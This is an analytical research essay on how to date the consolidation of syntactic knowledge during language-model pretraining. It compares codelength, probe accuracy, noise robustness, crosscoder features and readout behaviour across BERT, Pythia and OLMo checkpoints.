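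Checkpoint spacing probably can't explain why BERT's codelength fell for so long, but it could hide a short lag in Pythia. Van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmark tests on checkpoints at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and every 10,000 steps after that. If they probed the same checkpoints, F1 and codelength could have levelled off several thousand steps apart without the gap showing in the results.

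Two other explanations for the difference between BERT's and Pythia's part-of-speech results are less convincing. The label sets can't account for it, because both studies used the same 51 classes. The fall in the learning rate can't either, because nearly all of it came after step 10,000 in both models.

It is also unclear whether the Pythia result applies to larger models, since codelength curves for syntactic labels seem to be missing for OLMo and for Pythia models above 410 million parameters. *Model Internal Sleuthing* provides some indirect evidence from OLMo-2-7B. Selectivity rose throughout pretraining, while accuracy at predicting a word's dictionary form was higher at early checkpoints than in the finished model. As with Pythia-6.9B, these changes may mainly reflect a loss of information about word identity, so they don't show that codelength would have kept falling.

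## What consolidation could mean, and which measure dates it

Whether codelength dates the consolidation of syntax better than accuracy does depends on what consolidation means. In ordinary use it is the settling of a structure into lasting form, but a label such as part of speech can settle in at least four ways:

- A probe can predict the label about as accurately as it ever will.
- A probe can predict it about as cheaply as it ever will, counting the bits, examples or parameters it needs.
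- The layers and directions that carry the label have stopped moving.
- The information has become robust or useful. A probe can still read it after someone disturbs the hidden states, or the model itself relies on it to predict words.

None of these guarantees the others. Rotating all the model's vectors, for example, changes the directions but not how accurately or easily a newly trained probe can read a label. A probe could also read a label easily even if the label plays no part in the model's predictions.

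### One training run, several dates

The BERT results of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues show how far apart the dates can be for a single label, part of speech.

| What has to settle | Measure | Date in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Macro-F1 above 90% of its final value | Within 10,000 steps |
| Cost | Codelength ratio | After step 10,000, with no exact date |
| Layers | Centre of gravity of the layer weights | About step 500,000 |
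| Directions | Subspace angle between checkpoints | Still 5 to 20 degrees at step 2 million |
| Robustness or use | Added noise, or removal of the information | Not measured |

Two researchers could correctly date the consolidation of part of speech in the same run to 0.5% and 25% of pretraining if they defined consolidation differently. Codelength measures only how many bits are needed to encode the labels given the model's representations. Finding out when the directions that encode part of speech stop moving requires measuring the angles between them at different checkpoints.

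Research on other models has begun to fill the gap in the last row, though mostly with labels other than part of speech.

### How much noise a probe can survive

Reblitz-Richardson, whose probes for moral language reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 of OLMo-2 1B's training, also tested how well they withstood noise. The method is to train a linear probe on each layer's undisturbed hidden states, then add random noise to the test examples at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The critical noise is the first level at which accuracy drops below 60% (guessing would give 50%), so a higher value means a more robust probe. The table gives averages over the 16 layers.

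| Step | Accuracy (%) | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 73.1 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 94.2 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 94.6 | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 94.8 | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 95.3 | 4.7 |

Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, accuracy hardly changed while critical noise fell by three quarters. Taken at face value, this means the distinction became more fragile late in the series, which is the opposite of consolidation.

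Most of this fall comes from the size of the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state lies a distance d from the boundary between a linear probe's two answers. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leaves it on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 60% when σ is about 4d. If every hidden state shrinks by half, d and the critical noise also halve, although the two kinds of sentence are as well separated as before.

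Reblitz-Richardson therefore rescaled the hidden states to the same typical size in every layer and at every checkpoint, retrained the probes and repeated the test. Average critical noise was then 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. The noise levels are so widely spaced that a single layer moving from 10 to 30 would raise the average by 1.25, so the difference of 1.2 is no real change. After the correction, robustness seems to have levelled off at about the same time as accuracy.

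The result was similar for a harder set of sentences, in which the moral judgement depends on how words combine, as in lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. Critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8 without rescaling, but rose from 4.1 to 5.9 with it. Four layers each moving up one noise level, from 3 to 10, would be enough to produce that rise.

Reblitz-Richardson treats scale mainly as a problem for comparing layers, because hidden states are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones. The study still recommends raw noise for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer. But its own figures show raw critical noise falling to a quarter of its earlier value while the rescaled value holds steady, so the hidden states probably shrank during training. If so, comparisons over time need rescaling too.

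Some evidence suggests that robustness can differ when accuracy doesn't. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on fairy tales, a text by Darwin and a list of repeated slogans such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three cases, but the probes were least robust after fine-tuning on the slogans. Rescaling removed about two thirds of the gap, and the remaining difference between slogans and fairy tales was barely distinguishable from zero (0.44, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.91).

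Neither noise test used syntactic labels. Reblitz-Richardson did train a probe to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "She handed finished the report". Its average accuracy passed 70% at step 6,000 and reached 77% by step 36,000. Adding noise to that probe, with rescaled hidden states, would test more directly whether syntax becomes more robust after accuracy levels off.

### When accuracy falls

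Dating consolidation by final accuracy assumes that accuracy rises and then levels off. *Model Internal Sleuthing* probed OLMo-2-7B from step 5,000 to step 734,000, and Pythia-6.9B from step 1 to step 111,000, for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lemma, or dictionary form, which is "walk" for "walked". Accuracy for one of these two labels did not follow that pattern.

Lemma accuracy was highest at early checkpoints and tended to fall with further training, while lemma selectivity gradually rose. Selectivity is lemma accuracy minus accuracy on arbitrary labels, so it can rise while lemma accuracy falls only if accuracy on the arbitrary labels falls faster. For example, if lemma accuracy fell from 90% to 80% while selectivity rose from 5 to 12 points, accuracy on the arbitrary labels would have fallen from 85% to 68%.

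Judged by accuracy, the model was losing information about lemmas, or at least making it harder for a probe to extract, but judged by selectivity, its representation of lemmas was improving. A loss of information about word identity would explain both trends if it lowers a probe's accuracy more on the arbitrary labels than on the real ones. Dating consolidation to the first checkpoint that matches the final accuracy would also fail here, because the first such checkpoint came before the decline.

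Inflection is closer to syntax than lemmas are, and the results for it do not support late consolidation. Accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints, while selectivity rose over the first few checkpoints and then stayed near its final value. The two measures therefore roughly agree on timing for inflection but disagree for lemmas, where predicting the label is hard to separate from recognising the word.

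### The features behind subject–verb agreement

A probe can extract information that the model does not use. *Crosscoding Through Time* comes closer to measuring what a model uses, by estimating which parts of the model's hidden states affect its choice between correct and incorrect verb forms.

Its main tool is a crosscoder, a network that describes the hidden states of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Each feature is active on relatively few tokens and has a separate direction for each checkpoint, so a researcher can follow it through training even if its direction changes.

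The researchers take the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the correct one, and estimate how much this difference would rise if a feature were set to zero. This rise is the feature's effect on agreement, and a large rise means that the feature was helping the model choose correctly. Each checkpoint's share is the size of the effect there divided by the sum of the sizes over all checkpoints. The table shows these shares for four features of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

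| The feature is active on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy was near chance at 128 million tokens, passed 90% by 4 billion and stayed stable. But the features it relied on kept changing, and the preposition feature mattered almost only at the end. In general, features for particular word pieces lost importance while features for grammatical categories gained it. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend up to 3 trillion tokens, about 90 times as much text as it took for its agreement accuracy to mostly level off.

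This is the best evidence that something specific to syntax keeps changing after accuracy has stopped rising, but the effects are approximations based on gradients, the researchers labelled the features by hand, and the analysis covers only one middle layer. The "man" feature also loses almost all its effect at 4 billion tokens and then regains it. The model may have stopped using the feature for a while, or the crosscoder may have divided the same information differently among its features. Comparing several separately trained crosscoders would help distinguish these explanations.

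### The argument for codelength

The case for dating consolidation by codelength rests on four premises:

1. Flat probe accuracy doesn't mean that the representation has stopped changing.
2. If codelength falls while accuracy stays the same, the relation between representation and label has become simpler for the chosen probes.
3. That simplicity is a property of the representation.
4. The ease with which a probe can read a label tracks what the model has settled on.

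If all four premises are true, a model is still consolidating syntax after accuracy levels off, for as long as the codelength of syntactic labels keeps falling. The later premises are harder to defend than the earlier ones.

### Does flat accuracy hide change?

There is good evidence that a representation can change while accuracy stays flat. Agreement features in Pythia-1B changed after the model's accuracy had stabilised, and in BERT, part-of-speech information moved to different layers long after F1 had converged.

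However, much of this change may be irrelevant. Reblitz-Richardson's uncorrected noise measurements appeared to show a large late change in how the model encodes moral language, but most of it disappeared after rescaling. The premise therefore shows only that late consolidation is possible. Showing that it happens requires a measure that picks out the changes that matter for syntax, as codelength is supposed to do.

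### Does a shorter code mean a simpler relation?

This follows almost directly from the definition of codelength. If the total number of bits falls while the labels, probes, prior and training procedure stay the same, the representation now allows a shorter description of the labels.

Whether the premise is sound depends on what "simpler" means. It is sound if "simpler" includes more confident predictions, though ordinary cross-entropy would show those too. If "simpler" means that the probe itself takes fewer bits to describe, nobody has yet shown that this happened late in BERT's training, because the published curves show only the total codelength.

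### Does the simplicity belong to the representation?

There is a good argument that differences in codelength between checkpoints come from the model's hidden states, because in a careful comparison nothing else differs. Voita and Titov's results also support this, since the codelength of real part-of-speech tags given ELMo's representations barely depended on the size of the probe.

The argument shows that the change comes from the representation, but not that it concerns syntax. Critical noise fell in OLMo-2 1B largely because the hidden states shrank, and lemma selectivity probably rose because individual words became harder to identify. The representation changed in both cases, but a researcher who took the score at face value would misunderstand how. Codelength can mislead in the same way, since some variational codes also depend on scale.

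The date can also depend on the probe, as the XOR example showed, so neither a linear probe nor an MLP gives a date that depends only on the representation.

A researcher can still make the premise more plausible by repeating the measurement on rescaled hidden states, using both a linear probe and a small MLP, and both kinds of code. If codelength levels off at about the same checkpoint every time, the result probably isn't an artifact of the method. If the dates differ, the researcher should report each one with the probe and code used to obtain it.

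### Does ease of reading track what the model has settled on?

The last premise links the probe to the model, and has the least support. *Learning to Read Out* studied a closely related question by comparing what a probe can predict from hidden states with what the model does. As its last step, a language model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, called the readout, to score every possible next token. After "The keys to the cabinet", "are" should score higher than "is". The researchers recorded how often the model scored the correct verb higher, and trained linear probes to predict from the same hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural.

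The table gives accuracies for Pythia-1B, in percent. Guessing would give 50%.

| Example | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Model, step 2,000 | Model, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 45 | 97 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The judge by the street | 53 | 98 | 48 | 93 | 97 |
| The author that admires the senators | 56 | 100 | 22 | 55 | 79 |

At step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through pretraining, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's verb choices were at chance or below. The model had learned this information since step 0 but did not yet use it to choose the verb.

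The delay was short for simple sentences. Pythia-1B chose the correct verb form in 80% of them by step 1,000 and in all of them by step 2,000. This fits the premise fairly well, since a label that was easy to read soon affected the model's behaviour. Experiments on the step-1,000 checkpoint also suggest that the model already relied on a small part of its hidden states. The researchers chose eight directions that contribute to the choice between verb forms and removed them from the hidden states. This took away at most 1% of the hidden states' length, but accuracy fell from 78% to 50%.

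Relative clauses are the strongest evidence against the premise. In "The author that admires the senators", the verb has to agree with "author", not with the nearer noun "senators". The probe reached 100% accuracy at step 512, but the model chose the correct verb only 79% of the time at the end of training. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the final figures were 100% for the probe and 75% for the model. Probe accuracy therefore dates consolidation to the first 512 steps, whereas a behavioural measure would not count it as complete even at the end of training.

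The probe doesn't always improve before the model does. When Pythia-6.9B was tested on "herself" versus "himself", the two improved together. At step 2,000 the model was correct in 90% of cases and the probe in 85%, although the two percentages come from partly different sets of sentences.

### Why the output can lag behind the probe

The readout has to be learned too, so the model's behaviour isn't a neutral measure of when it learned syntax. In Pythia, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. To test whether it was limiting performance, the researchers passed hidden states from one checkpoint through readouts from others. For the agreement sentences at step 512, no readout from another intermediate checkpoint did better than chance. A slow readout therefore can't fully explain the model's poor performance at that step, and the hidden states probably had to change before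 subject number could affect the choice of verb.

The researchers also trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. At the normal rate and at four times that rate, the model's output caught up with the probe by step 1,024. At a quarter of the normal rate, it took until step 2,048. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats (about 0.09 bits) per token. The label was the next token's frequency, which is not a syntactic property, and each condition had only one run. Still, the experiment suggests that an optimiser setting can change when information that a probe can detect shows up in the model's output, with little effect on the final loss.

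A gap between probe and output also doesn't prove that the information failed to reach the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two answers are equally likely to be correct. A model always gives the first answer a score of 0, and gives the second −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is correct. It therefore always chooses the first answer and is wrong half the time, even though the correct answer can always be determined from its scores. A probe on the scores could be right on all of the model's errors, just as a probe on the hidden state could.

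The relative-clause results therefore show that the model chose the wrong verb, but not that subject number was missing from its scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared probes on the hidden state with probes on the scores in a memory task, where Pythia-1.4B had to recall which item went with which name. They found no detectable advantage for the hidden-state probes on the finished model's errors.

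They also tested whether the model responded when they pushed its hidden states toward an answer. The table shows how many of the model's errors this corrected.

| Step | Errors | Pushed towards the correct answer | Pushed towards the probe's answer | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

The model had developed most of its responsiveness to a push towards the correct answer by step 8,000. When the researchers pushed it towards the probe's answer instead, the success rate kept rising through the last checkpoint, which may be at least partly because the probe's answers became more accurate. Even a direct intervention can therefore give two different dates, depending on the target answer. A response to an artificial push also doesn't show that the model normally uses the same direction, and the researchers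 didn't change the same layer at every checkpoint.

### A direct test for codelength

The readout study used probe accuracy to measure what the hidden states contain, so it doesn't rule out a closer link between codelength and the model's use of that information. At step 512, a probe might read subject number with 97% accuracy but still need many bits to extract it. If codelength then fell as the model began to use the information, it would date the change in behaviour better than accuracy does. If codelength had already reached its minimum by step 512, it would date the change no better than accuracy.

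Pythia's public checkpoints make this fairly easy to test. For each type of agreement sentence, a researcher could measure the codelength of subject number, separating the bits that encode the data from the bits that encode the probe, and record how often the model chooses the correct verb. To see how much the model relies on the directions the probe uses, the researcher could remove them and compare the damage with that from removing random directions.

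Relative clauses would be the most informative case, because the model's accuracy on them rose from 55% at step 2,000 to 79% at the end of training, while the probe had been at its ceiling since step 512. If codelength kept falling over the same period, that would be good evidence for the last premise. A flat codelength would suggest that it measures when syntactic information becomes easy to extract, which may be long before the model learns to use it.
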